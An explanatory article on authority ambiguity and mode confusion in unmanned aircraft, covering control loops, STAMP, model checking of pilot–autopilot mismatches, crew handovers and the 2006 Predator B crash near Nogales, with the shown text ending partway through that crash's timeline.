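# Authority ambiguity in unmanned aircraft: who holds control, and how the beliefs of aircraft and supervisor diverge

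## Who controls an unmanned aircraft: people, software and links

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person on the ground may steer it by radio, onboard software may fly it along a planned route, or the two may alternate. On some flights, several ground stations can send it commands. Authority, the power to give commands that the aircraft will carry out, can therefore change hands during a flight. Authority ambiguity arises when it is unclear who holds that power, or when people believe one party holds it and the software is operating as if another does. Engineers treat it as a safety problem because it can cause a crash even when all the equipment works.

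In an invented example, a small fixed-wing drone is inspecting a power line. Its supervisor (the person who sets goals for an aircraft, watches it and may intervene, while software does the flying) notices something odd on a pylon, switches the aircraft to manual and steers it round for a second look. She then presses the button that returns it to its automatic route, lets go of the sticks and turns to the photographs. The radio link drops that one command, so the aircraft's mode (the setting that determines how the software responds to commands and events) is still "manual". In this aircraft's manual mode, centred sticks mean straight and level flight. The supervisor believes the software is flying the route, but it will hold height and heading until she moves the sticks. The ground rises 600 metres ahead, and at 12 metres a second the aircraft will get there in 50 seconds.

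No component had failed. Radios lose messages, and the autopilot kept to the last mode command it had received. Her screen showed the word "manual", but in a corner she was not looking at.

People describing such a flight tend to say that the aircraft "believed" she was flying. The word is harmless as long as it refers only to a stored value that the software acts on, not to a mental state.

### The chain from hand to control surface

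A ground control station is the equipment on the ground, or on a ship, through which people command an aircraft and see its reports. Software in the station turns each click or stick movement into a short digital message, which a radio sends to the aircraft. The autopilot, a computer on board, reads the message, checks whether the current mode allows it, and works out what the motors and the control surfaces (the hinged panels that make an aeroplane roll, pitch and turn) should do. Small electric motors then move the panels. The autopilot repeats these calculations and adjustments many times a second, whether or not a message has arrived from the ground, so an aircraft that nobody is directing can still look well flown.

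Reports come back along the same path. Many drones use the MAVLink protocol. Its published common message set, which has 232 messages and 171 commands of its own, gives a fair picture of the traffic. The most basic report is the heartbeat, which shows that a system is present and responding and gives its type, mode and status. Other messages give the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, latitude and longitude, height above sea level and above its home point, remaining battery charge, and the share of messages the link has dropped.

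Much of what appears on the screen is an estimate. MAVLink has one message for the raw position from the satellite receiver and another for the filtered position, which the software estimates from several sensors. A battery reading of −1 means that the autopilot is not sending the figure. If the software's estimate is wrong, the screen shows the same error, so the supervisor's information can match the aircraft's even though both are wrong.

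Commands sent up to the aircraft are uncertain for a simpler reason. *MAVLink Basics*, from the developers of the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, warns that the MAVLink protocol does not guarantee delivery, so a ground station must often check the vehicle's state to find out whether it has carried out a command. The protocol prescribes this check for some traffic. When a station changes a stored parameter, the aircraft should broadcast the new value so that every listening station has the current list, and the sender should try again if it hears nothing in time. The supervisor in the van had no such help, and she assumed that pressing the button had worked.

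### Piloting and supervising

She also switched roles twice within about a minute, from supervisor to pilot and back. In direct piloting, a person watches the aircraft's attitude and path and corrects them continuously, so if they are wrong about what the aircraft is doing, they see evidence of it within seconds. In supervision, the software makes those corrections. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in today's aircraft, in which the human sets the goal, supervises and intervenes, and the autopilot handles only feedback control of the aircraft.

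*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) models an abstract system that takes the division of labour further. The operator states the aims and limits of the mission and never moves a control surface, even indirectly. A program called the fleet controller draws up a plan for the operator to approve or deny. It then passes tasks to each aircraft's flight controller, which manages position, attitude and path through the aircraft's subsystems.

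In such a system, the person commands software that makes its own decisions. A pilot needs to know where the aircraft is and how it is moving. A supervisor needs the same information in less detail, but must also know what goal the software is pursuing, which plan it is using and what would make it change that plan. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the operator, the fleet controller and the flight controller each have a separate picture of the environment and the mission. The same fact about the mission is therefore held in three places, one of them the operator's mind, and the system's designers need a way to keep all three consistent.

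An operator who supervises an unmanned aircraft may still have to pilot it, after spending some time not flying. Johnson and colleagues point out that in certain conditions the operator may have to override the automation and return to lower-level control, which can overload them if the designers have not allowed for it.

### Four senses of "having control"

"Who has control?" sounds like one question, but crews, lawyers and programmers use the same words for different things.

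One is legal responsibility, the duty to secure a safe outcome and to answer for it. For small drones in the United States, eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* (2016), a section of the federal aviation regulations, makes one designated person directly responsible for the operation and the final authority over it. A neighbouring section (eCFR, 2016) lets someone without a pilot's certificate work the controls if the remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over at once. The law thus allows one person to be responsible for the flight while another works the controls. Responsibility may move further from the controls in future. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would have companies name an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The final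 text was still under federal review when Ryan (2026) reported on it on 3 December in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

A crew's procedures also assign roles, which the software has no record of unless someone enters them. A briefing or checklist settles who flies which leg, who operates the camera and who stands by to take over. *RPAS Pilot-in-Command*, a text on crew roles, says the UK Civil Aviation Authority calls the person in charge the commander. The commander is responsible for the safety of the flight and supervises whoever is in direct control.

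Software enforces its own permissions. In MAVLink, a ground station can request or release control of an aircraft, and a request can be refused with the reason "Already under control". *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposes finer distinctions for QGroundControl, a program for ground stations. One primary station would have exclusive manual control, while secondary stations could still send commands and whole missions. A crew can grant wider permissions than it realizes, because the request specifies secondary stations as an unbroken range of identity numbers. A crew that enters stations 200 and 254 also admits the 53 numbers between them, so the proposal adds an on-screen warning. The software also relies on procedure. Introducing an earlier version of the scheme, Davidsastresas (2025) noted that it does not attempt to cover security and assumes that all the operators are in contact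 and cooperating.

The last is actual effect, which is whatever is determining the aircraft's path at this moment. It might be a person's input on the control stick, a route someone uploaded an hour ago, or a rule in the autopilot that nobody on site remembers.

All four can point to different parties at once. Suppose the power-line firm sends three people on a longer inspection. Ruth is the remote pilot in command. The flight plan assigns the northern half of the line to Tomas, who is at a second station up the valley, and the aircraft entered that half two minutes ago. Ines, at the original station, has not yet released manual control, so Tomas's joystick does nothing. The battery has fallen below a set level, so the autopilot has turned the aircraft toward home.

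| Sense of control | What settles it | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | Aviation law | Ruth |
| Assigned role | The crew's plan and procedures | Tomas |
| Software permission | Settings in the stations and the aircraft | Ines |
| Actual effect | Whatever is directing the flight path now | The autopilot's low-battery rule |

Each of the three people could truthfully say "I have control", but a single row of the table does not give any of them authority, in the sense of commands that the aircraft will carry out. Ines's permission has no effect if her radio cuts out or the return-home mode does not respond to the sticks. Ruth must answer for a flight that she may have no means of directing, and she cannot carry out that responsibility without authority. A National Academies publication connects the two for the simplest case: even when the whole flight is preprogrammed,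 the remote pilot must be able to take direct command, because otherwise he or she cannot exercise the responsibility to avoid collisions and give way.

### The authority to decide who has authority

Whether Ines's sticks would work depends on the mode the aircraft is in. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008) centre their account of shared control on this dependence in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*. They require a system to offer several operating modes for the same task, each of which gives particular powers and duties to the operator and the machine. When landing in full manual mode, for example, the operator flies the aircraft down by remote control. In full automatic, the aircraft lands itself and nobody can intervene. In automatic with veto, the aircraft lands itself, but the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over.

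They divide each task into four stages, observe, orient, decide and act, and each stage has its own set of modes. One task they sketch has one mode for observing, two for orienting, two for deciding and three for acting. If a designer lets the modes vary independently, that task can run under twelve different divisions of labour (1 × 2 × 2 × 3). An aircraft has many tasks, so "automatic" on a status line leaves out most of the detail about who may do what.

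Each stage of each task must have an active mode at every moment, and somebody or something has to choose it. Saget and colleagues call the authority to select operating modes, and so to assign responsibilities, a second level of authority sharing. They add that operators and machines could prefer different modes, so the system needs a process for deciding between them.

In one of the invented flights, the supervisor in the van had the authority to choose the mode and used it, but her choice never reached the aircraft. In the flight with Ruth's crew, an engineer had decided long before take-off that the software may change the mode by itself below a certain charge. People often exercise authority over authority this way, in advance and nowhere near the flight. A small movement can also be enough to transfer control. The items still pending for the QGroundControl proposal include an optional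 mechanism that would take control automatically when someone moves a joystick beyond a threshold.

Asking who controls the aircraft can always lead to the further question of who decides that. In practice, the questions stop at a priority that someone wrote into the code or at the legal rule that one person has final authority. The party with priority in the code may not be the person with final legal authority.

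Saget and colleagues argue that interaction between human and machine should make their understanding of the situation, the system and the operator more alike, and they expect this to bring their preferences about the mode closer together. This is a design argument for a prototype in which one operator supervises about a dozen simulated rotary-wing drones guarding an airbase, and they ran no experiment to test it. The argument is plausible, but an operator and software with identical information can still have different priorities, for instance when the software puts saving the aircraft first and the operator puts finishing the search first.

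### The control loop, and accidents with nothing broken

Safety engineers can describe these arrangements more generally using STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as inadequate control of a whole system. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the idea in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World*.

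Its basic unit is a loop. A controller is any person or software that gives commands to a process and receives information about it. These commands, called control actions, change the process, and feedback updates the controller's process model, which is what the controller takes to be true about the process. The controller acts on this model and has no other access to the process. Thomas (2020), in teaching slides, describes the process model as "beliefs" and adds the control algorithm, the part of the controller that picks an action based on those beliefs. A thermostat's process model may contain only the current and target temperatures, while an air traffic controller needs a very large model.

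*Engineering a Safer World* lists four conditions for control: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process being controlled. The supervisor in the van had the first three. She wanted the aircraft on its route, she had a button, and the heartbeat delivered the true mode to her screen. But her model was wrong about the autopilot rather than the airframe. In supervised flight the control loops are nested, so the autopilot controls the airframe and is also part of the process that the supervisor controls.

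Unlike older thinking about accidents, STAMP holds that they can happen even when no component has failed. Leveson's examples come from spaceflight. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still descending and shut down the engines. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, and it was lost shortly after launch because an assumption in that software no longer held. Leveson argues that in both cases the individual components met their specified requirements, and the error lay in how their behaviour combined.

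Whether any part failed depends partly on how "failure" is defined. If it means departing from a specification, a part that meets a bad specification has not failed, though some engineers would simply say that the software was wrong. Either way, every part would have passed a test against its requirements, and a second copy of the same software would have done the same thing at the same moment. For this reason STPA, the STAMP-based hazard analysis method taught in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), examines the commands and feedback between the parts.

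### Authority gaps and authority overlaps

Unlike a single control loop, an unmanned aircraft often has several possible controllers. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that each controller's process model must then be consistent with the other controllers' models as well as with the process itself. Their models of who holds authority can become inconsistent in two opposite ways.

An authority gap is a state in which no controller is exercising control because each believes another has it. The flight along the power line is an example. A larger gap was part of the background to the 1994 incident in which US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. An aircraft surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for identifying and tracking aircraft south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking aircraft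 in his area too, and acted accordingly. The same pattern occurs outside aviation. In one steelworks, a broken signal between the blast furnace and the transport department went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

An authority overlap is a state in which two controllers each believe they have control and may give conflicting commands. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after an onboard automatic collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source, whether that was the system or the controller.

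Authority overlaps and gaps depend here more on what the controllers believe than on how many there are. There is no overlap when two stations share an aircraft under a clear rule, with one flying it manually and the other controlling its route. There is also no gap when every station correctly lists an aircraft as uncontrolled, though the aircraft may need attention soon. Kopeikin and colleagues include shared authority and the transfer of authority among nine kinds of interaction that designers deliberately build into aerospace systems.

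Problems seem to be more common where control is shared. *Engineering a Safer World* cites a finding from the steel industry that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of co-activity, although these made up only a small part of the total. The finding may not carry over to aircraft, and it does not show how many of those incidents involved confusion over who was in charge. Still, it suggests that areas where two controllers overlap deserve more scrutiny than their share of the work would indicate.

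An overlap also tends to be easy to notice, because the aircraft soon does something that one of the two controllers did not ask for. A gap causes no such unexpected behavior. For most of those 50 seconds, the drone in the valley flies straight and level, much as it would on a straight stretch of its route, and a supervisor who glanced up from the photographs would see nothing in its movement to correct.

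## How the beliefs of aircraft and supervisor come apart

In July 2011 a team from Onera, the French aerospace research agency, was flying an unmanned helicopter called Ressac to test its planning software. The plan had three legs, to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma. Ressac was on its way to alpha when it began to rain, and the safety pilot, who could take over by hand at any time, threw a switch that cut out the automation. While bringing the helicopter in to land, the pilot happened to fly over alpha, so the software recorded the first leg as complete and moved on to the next. When the rain stopped, the pilot gave control back to the autopilot, and Ressac set off for beta while everyone on the ground expected it to head for alpha. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais report in *What the heck is it doing?* that the operators began to panic, and that nobody, including about a dozen other team members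 working on the test, interpreted the helicopter's behaviour correctly.

The people on the ground always knew who was flying. The software did not, because it never received the position of the safety pilot's switch. Ressac's rules allowed a change of leg only under the autopilot, and the software's stored values still listed the autopilot as flying. This error about who was in control led to an error about the plan, which remained when the autopilot took over again.

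### What the beliefs can be about

A belief divergence is a difference between the process models of two controllers, or between a process model and the facts. It can concern who holds control, but it can also concern the mode, as when two parties agree that the software is flying but disagree about whether it is following a route or heading home. They can also differ over the aircraft's physical state (its position, height, speed and battery charge, or whether it is on the ground) and over its surroundings, such as terrain, wind and other traffic. At Ressac's test, they differed over the plan (the route, the current leg and what the aircraft will do at the end of it).

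The aircraft and supervisor can also be wrong about what the other knows, which designers easily overlook. An autopilot may record that it sent a low-battery warning but not whether a person read it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an imbalance between operator and machine. The operator has some knowledge, possibly faulty, of the machine's abilities and state. Software that can change its own level of autonomy ought to hold similar information about the operator, but it rarely does, because designers often treat the operator as a backup that never fails. Supervisors, in turn, assume the aircraft has information that it lacks. For example, someone who can see a crane from the van may forget that the crane isn't on the aircraft's map.

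### Routes to divergence

Reports take time to arrive, and some never do. If an aircraft flies at 12 metres a second and its reports are two seconds old, it is 24 metres ahead of its symbol on the map. That error is small and fairly steady. A mode report that is two seconds old, however, is either right or completely wrong. If the message announcing a change is lost, the station may show the old mode until another report gets through. A complete loss of the link is worse, because the aircraft may then change mode when a timer runs out, while it cannot report the change.

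Wrong sensor data can make two controllers work against each other even when they have the same goal. Pizziol and colleagues imagine two controllers in charge of an aircraft's height, both aiming for 5,000 feet. One estimates the current height at 6,000 feet and tries to descend, while the other estimates it at 4,000 feet and tries to climb. Pizziol and colleagues call this a knowledge conflict, to distinguish it from a conflict over goals or over a limited resource such as engine thrust. Faulty readings can also cause software to register an event that hasn't happened, such as a landing.

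The beliefs of aircraft and supervisor can diverge without any faulty data when the aircraft changes mode automatically. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call a mode change "indirect" when the system makes it by itself, based on the pilot's earlier inputs, the system's internal logic and the conditions it senses. The supervisor has no memory of making an indirect change, as they would after pressing a mode button, so they can detect it only from the display or the way the aircraft moves.

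Software can also revise a plan after someone has approved it. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, together with its obstacle-avoidance module. The autopilot sets waypoints toward the next point of the mission without accounting for obstacles. Throughout the flight, the avoidance module checks these waypoints against the camera's view and replaces them where a collision looks likely. In some of the roughly 5,000 simulated flights, the replacements became inconsistent near obstacles, and the drone wavered before flying between them. In open country the drone follows the approved route, so a supervisor has good reason to expect it to keep doing so. But the approved route no longer predicts the drone's path near obstacles, where she would most want to know it.

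Finally, a supervisor can have accurate, prompt information and still misunderstand what the software will do with it. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, expect predicting the software to get harder, because the technologies behind autonomy give machines more complicated internal states and responses to those states. A supervisor can also misjudge simple abilities. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, model a supervisor who judges a robot's safety by mentally simulating its motion. If she underestimates how sharply it can turn, she overestimates the danger zone around an obstacle and intervenes when the robot would have turned away in time. They estimated each supervisor's mental boundary from past interventions and made the robots stay inside it. In a user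 study, this reduced needless interventions compared with a standard safety controller (p = 0.0328).

The model assumes that supervisors err on the side of caution. McPherson and colleagues do not consider supervisors who overestimate the robot's agility and would therefore intervene too late.

### Four combinations of belief about control

With one supervisor and one aircraft, beliefs about who holds control can combine in four ways.

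| | Supervisor takes herself to be in control | Supervisor takes the software to be in control |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft takes the supervisor to be in control | Agreement on manual flight: she steers and the aircraft responds | Authority gap, each defers: she watches, and the software waits for her commands |
| Aircraft takes its software to be in control | Authority overlap, each claims control: both give commands, and a priority rule decides which ones take effect | Agreement on supervised flight: the software steers and she monitors it |

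Agreement between the aircraft and its supervisor about who holds control makes the aircraft predictable but does not guarantee that anyone can control it. If the radio fails during manual flight, both may briefly believe that the supervisor is still the pilot, although her commands no longer reach the aircraft.

In a gap, the aircraft does whatever its manual mode does when no commands come in. The drone above the power line kept flying straight, but another design might hover until its battery ran low.

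The outcome of an overlap depends on who can take control from whom. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three increasing levels of authority over a resource. Access lets a controller use the resource to pursue a goal. Pre-emption also lets it take the resource from another controller that is using it. A control guarantee also prevents the other controller from taking it back. If both parties have pre-emption, they can keep seizing control from each other indefinitely. If both have only access, each has to wait for the other to release the resource. This prevents a struggle but can leave the resource idle if each wrongly believes the other is still using it.

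Ressac's software and safety pilot were in an overlap during the rain, but there was no struggle because the switch gave the pilot a control guarantee. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which an overlap did lead to a struggle. Thirteen people with experience of operating robots each drove a ground robot from a closed room, using a video picture. The robot drove itself to a search area, where the participant took over with a joystick to read the messages on the two sides of a target. During this task, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched modes and set off for its base. Any movement of the joystick still overrode the software until the participant let go.

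The right response was to let the robot leave, but nine of the thirteen participants kept steering it back to the target, and it rolled away again each time they released the stick. On the screen, the battery icon had turned orange with a message below it, the new mode had flashed twice, and the mission stage had changed to "Back to Base". All nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of these changes in the 50 seconds available. The eye tracker showed that none of them had looked at the battery icon. They spent 95 percent of those 50 seconds looking at the video, compared with 82 percent for the four who let the robot go.

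The participants knew the procedure. Each had practised this exact event once in training, and the researchers had checked their understanding. Dehais and colleagues conclude that conflict with the machine narrows attention, but the sample is small and there was no comparison run without a conflict. The nine had also been looking at fewer parts of the screen than the other four since the start of the mission, so their absorption in the video may have caused them to miss the warning, and the conflict may then have narrowed their attention further.

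### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Two terms from cockpit research describe what happened to the nine. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as an automated system behaving differently from what its operator expects. Mode confusion occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. On these definitions, mode confusion can last a long time, and a surprise is an event that may reveal it. An operator who has the mode right can still be surprised if they misunderstand what that mode does.

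*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) treats a system as a black box, in which two modes differ only if the system may behave differently in future. A mode confusion is therefore an automation surprise that matters for safety. The formal definition also allows the operator to be uncertain. An operator who knows that the aircraft may turn either left or right is not surprised by either, so her model does not have to match the machine's exactly. The machine only has to do what her model requires and avoid what her model rules out.

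They trace mode confusion to four causes. The operator may misunderstand the system, simplify their understanding of it by leaving out something relevant to safety, fail to perceive an event, or perceive it and then lose track of the mode. A remedy for one cause can fail to help with another. Better training would help an operator who had never heard of the low-battery rule, but Dehais and colleagues' participants had heard of it and missed the event.

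A small mistake can make a crew's beliefs about an aircraft diverge from what it is doing. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew probably confused two descent modes that used similar figures. They meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so they could not see the ground approaching.

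A surprise tends to come well after the divergence. Bredereke and Lankenau give a small abstract example of a machine with four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. After a certain second input, the machine and the mental model are in different modes, but the machine's next output is still the one the user expects. The machine does something unexpected only at the fourth input.

Woods and Sarter found a similar delay among airline crews. Crews generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the height at which it should have levelled off, rather than from displays of what the automation was doing. By the time they noticed, there might be little time to recover. The danger was greatest when the automation acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, users did not fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback about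 what it was doing and would do next.

### Pairing a machine model with a user model

Analysts can look for such divergences before anyone flies. They describe the machine's modes and the events that change them, then do the same for the user's understanding of the machine. Running both descriptions on the same events shows which combinations of actual and believed mode can occur. Degani and Heymann (2002) developed one version of this method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*. According to Bredereke and Lankenau's summary, Degani and Heymann combine separate models of the machine and the user, then search the combined states for those that indicate mode confusion.

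Rushby does the comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The pilot in the model is a crude list of rules, less realistic than a test pilot in a simulator. But the model checker tries every possible sequence, and a test pilot can try only a small fraction of them. A plausible model of the pilot drawn from training material is enough, even if the analyst doesn't know what a real pilot is thinking, because the aim is to find designs that make errors more likely.

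Rushby's test case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain, flying a simulated MD-88 airliner, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and set that height on the autopilot, which armed a function called altitude capture to stop the climb there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, whereas earlier in the climb it would only have changed how fast the aircraft went up. With capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. On passing 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," although the function had armed and the autopilot had since disarmed it. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain pressed another button.

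In Rushby's user model, the pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot switches it off. The machine model had two variables, the climb mode and whether capture was armed. The program Murφ then searched for any sequence of events that left the pilot expecting the aircraft to stop at the chosen height when the machine was not set to do so, or the reverse. It found one in 0.24 seconds: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the chosen height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

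Leveson and Palmer had already found the same flaw by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby added the repair to the model, Murφ found a new mismatch in which selecting "altitude hold" during the climb disarmed capture without changing the pilot's mental model. Correcting that exposed another mismatch. After one more change, Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no error. Rushby does not know how faithfully the model represents the real MD-88 autopilot, so the result demonstrates the method but does not certify any aircraft.

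The method can also test a display. Rushby gave the simulated pilot a faulty memory, so that the pilot's belief about capture could flip at any time, and Murφ reported numerous errors. Rushby then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot read it before every action, and the errors at the moment of action disappeared. This proves that the light gives enough information to someone who looks at it. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not assess excessive demands on attention. In Dehais and colleagues' study, nine of the thirteen participants had enough information on the screen but did not look at it.

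Others have since applied model checking to specifications for machines with a human driver. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 52 transitions that broke at least one of its rules about interface ambiguity. In these transitions, the system did not communicate its internal state effectively.

### A worked example with three modes

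A simple invented drone with three modes shows how to apply the method by hand. In MANUAL it follows the sticks, in MISSION it flies a stored route, and in RETURN it flies home and ignores the sticks. The supervisor has a button for each mode, and each button works from any mode. The drone also switches to RETURN by itself if the battery runs low in MANUAL or MISSION. The supervisor knows about the buttons but not the battery rule, and she does not check the mode display.

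The drone has three modes, and the supervisor can believe it is in any of them, which makes nine pairs of actual and believed modes. Suppose the drone starts in MANUAL, the supervisor believes this, and every command arrives. Pressing a button changes the drone's mode and the supervisor's belief to the same mode, which gives three matching pairs. A low battery changes only the drone's mode, which adds two mismatched pairs. From either of those, another low-battery event changes nothing and any button restores a match, so only these five pairs can occur.

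| Drone's mode | Supervisor's belief | How the pair arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANUAL | MANUAL | At the start, or by the manual button | Match |
| MISSION | MISSION | By the mission button | Match |
| RETURN | RETURN | By the return button | Match |
| RETURN | MANUAL | Low battery during manual flight | Mismatch |
| RETURN | MISSION | Low battery on the stored route | Mismatch |

When the drone is in RETURN and the supervisor believes it is in MANUAL, there is an authority overlap. She will probably notice within seconds, because the sticks do nothing. If she instead believes it is in MISSION, she is right that the software is in control, so the four-cell table would class this pair as an agreement, even though she is wrong about where the drone is going. If the next stretch of the route leads towards home, she will see nothing wrong until the drone fails to make a turn.

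The supervisor might then press the mission button to put the drone back on its route. The models of the drone and the supervisor would both be in MISSION again, so they would match, but the drone would now be flying away from home on a low battery. To catch that danger, an analyst would have to add the battery charge to both models.

None of the five pairs is an authority gap. The drone over the power line was in MANUAL while its supervisor believed it was in MISSION, a pair that is unreachable if every command arrives. If the model allows the radio to drop a command, the supervisor's belief can change while the drone's mode stays the same. All nine pairs are then reachable, and six of them are mismatches.

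Adding the battery rule to the supervisor's training removes both mismatches in the original model, but only if she notices when the battery runs low. If she knows the rule but cannot see the charge, she has to keep two possibilities in mind, MISSION and RETURN. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that tracking several alternatives can quickly become more than a person can manage.

### Why the risk stays hidden

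Most mismatches end without harm, because nobody needs to act while they last. Some invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a mismatch arises 0.01 times per flight hour, or once in 100 hours, and lasts two minutes, which is one thirtieth of an hour. Suppose also that an urgent need to intervene arises 0.02 times per hour, or once in 50 hours. If the two are independent, then:

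Share of time in a mismatch = 0.01 × 1/30 ≈ 0.00033

Hazardous coincidences per hour = 0.02 × 0.00033 ≈ 0.0000067

That is about 6.7 in a million per flight hour, or one coincidence every 150,000 hours. A company flying 10,000 hours a year would have about 100 mismatches a year, but only one in 1,500 would overlap with an urgent intervention, so the company would wait 15 years on average for one. Long before then, its staff could reasonably come to regard the mismatches as harmless. Woods and Sarter describe a similar pattern in airline operations, where coordination between crews and automation occasionally breaks down, usually without significant consequences.

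The calculation depends on independence, and the cases in this section give little reason to assume it. In Dehais and colleagues' experiment, the low battery both changed the robot's mode and created the situation the operator had to deal with. At Onera, rain made the safety pilot take over, which led to the mismatch. An intervention can cause a mismatch directly, since taking control and giving it back both change the mode. In the power line case, there would have been no command to lose if the supervisor had not stopped to look at the pylon.

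Mismatches also last longer when something goes wrong. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle" that the more trouble a controlled process has, the more monitoring, communication and attention it needs from people. A supervisor who would spot a wrong mode within two minutes on a quiet flight may take ten during an emergency. With the other figures unchanged, that would multiply the rate of coincidences by five.

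A common cause has a much larger effect. Suppose that one mismatch in ten comes from an event that also requires urgent action before the mismatch ends. These cases alone would occur 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times per hour, or once in 1,000 hours, which is 150 times the rate under independence. A company could correctly measure the frequencies of mismatches and urgent interventions from its logs, multiply them as above, and predict one such case every 15 years when about ten occur each year.

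## Handing control from one station or person to another

A handover is a planned transfer of authority from one person, station or program to another. During a handover, the same problem can easily cause both a mismatch over who holds control and an urgent need to act. Some handovers are routine, as when one crew launches a large military drone and passes it to another for the mission, or when pilots relieve each other on long flights. Crews also hand over control because equipment has failed. In November 2015, the starter-generator of an MQ-9 Reaper failed about 80 minutes into a flight, and the crew asked another crew nearby to take command. A ground control station error followed, and the flight ended in a deliberate crash, according to the U.S. Air Force.

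### The steps of a handover

Ines is due to pass manual control of the power-line aircraft to Tomas at the station up the valley. Tomas first requests control, naming the aircraft and the powers he wants, since he might need the camera but not the flight controls. If Ines released the aircraft without a request, Tomas might be reading a map or expecting a different aircraft.

Next, Tomas matches his controls to Ines's. A lever that stays where it is set takes effect as soon as its station gains control. If Ines is flying at 60 percent throttle and Tomas's throttle is closed, the motor will stop when he takes over, even though he hasn't touched the throttle. Settings stored in the station, such as a target height, can cause the same problem.

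Ines then releases control and Tomas accepts it, both aloud and through their stations. If she doesn't release control, his stick may do nothing or, if the software allows two pilots, both may be steering. If he doesn't accept it, she may stop flying before he starts, leaving an authority gap. Designers can prevent this gap by treating her release as an offer, so she keeps control until his acceptance reaches the aircraft.

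The aircraft should confirm the handover by reporting which station's commands it will now carry out. Ines and Tomas can agree over the radio about who has control and both be wrong, because the link may have dropped the message that changes the setting on board.

Both stations should then display the aircraft's report. If only Tomas's screen changes, Ines may try to take over when something goes wrong and waste time on controls that no longer work. If the aircraft refuses the handover and only his screen shows the refusal, she may leave her station while she still has control.

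### Two consoles near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed while patrolling the Mexican border in southern Arizona. Its wingspan was 66 feet and its maximum weight was 10,000 pounds. The manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, flew it under contract from a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that this was the first unmanned aircraft crash investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the fullest account of the flight.

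The station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever" with three positions. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it and stopped the engine, and the back position feathered the propeller (turned its blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag). On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris. Camera operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris on their console but stopped the engine on the pilot's.

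The pilot began his second shift of the night at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards, the lower screen on his console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The checklist for switching consoles called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. Under Customs and Border Protection's procedures, the avionics technician in the room should have acted as co-pilot and helped with the checklist, but this did not happen either.

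The checklist had five short items. The pilot said he had confirmed the first two, that the stability system was on and the ignition was "hot". The third was to match the condition lever. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and did not match the levers.

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The condition lever is in the stop position |
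| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture stops |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video stop |

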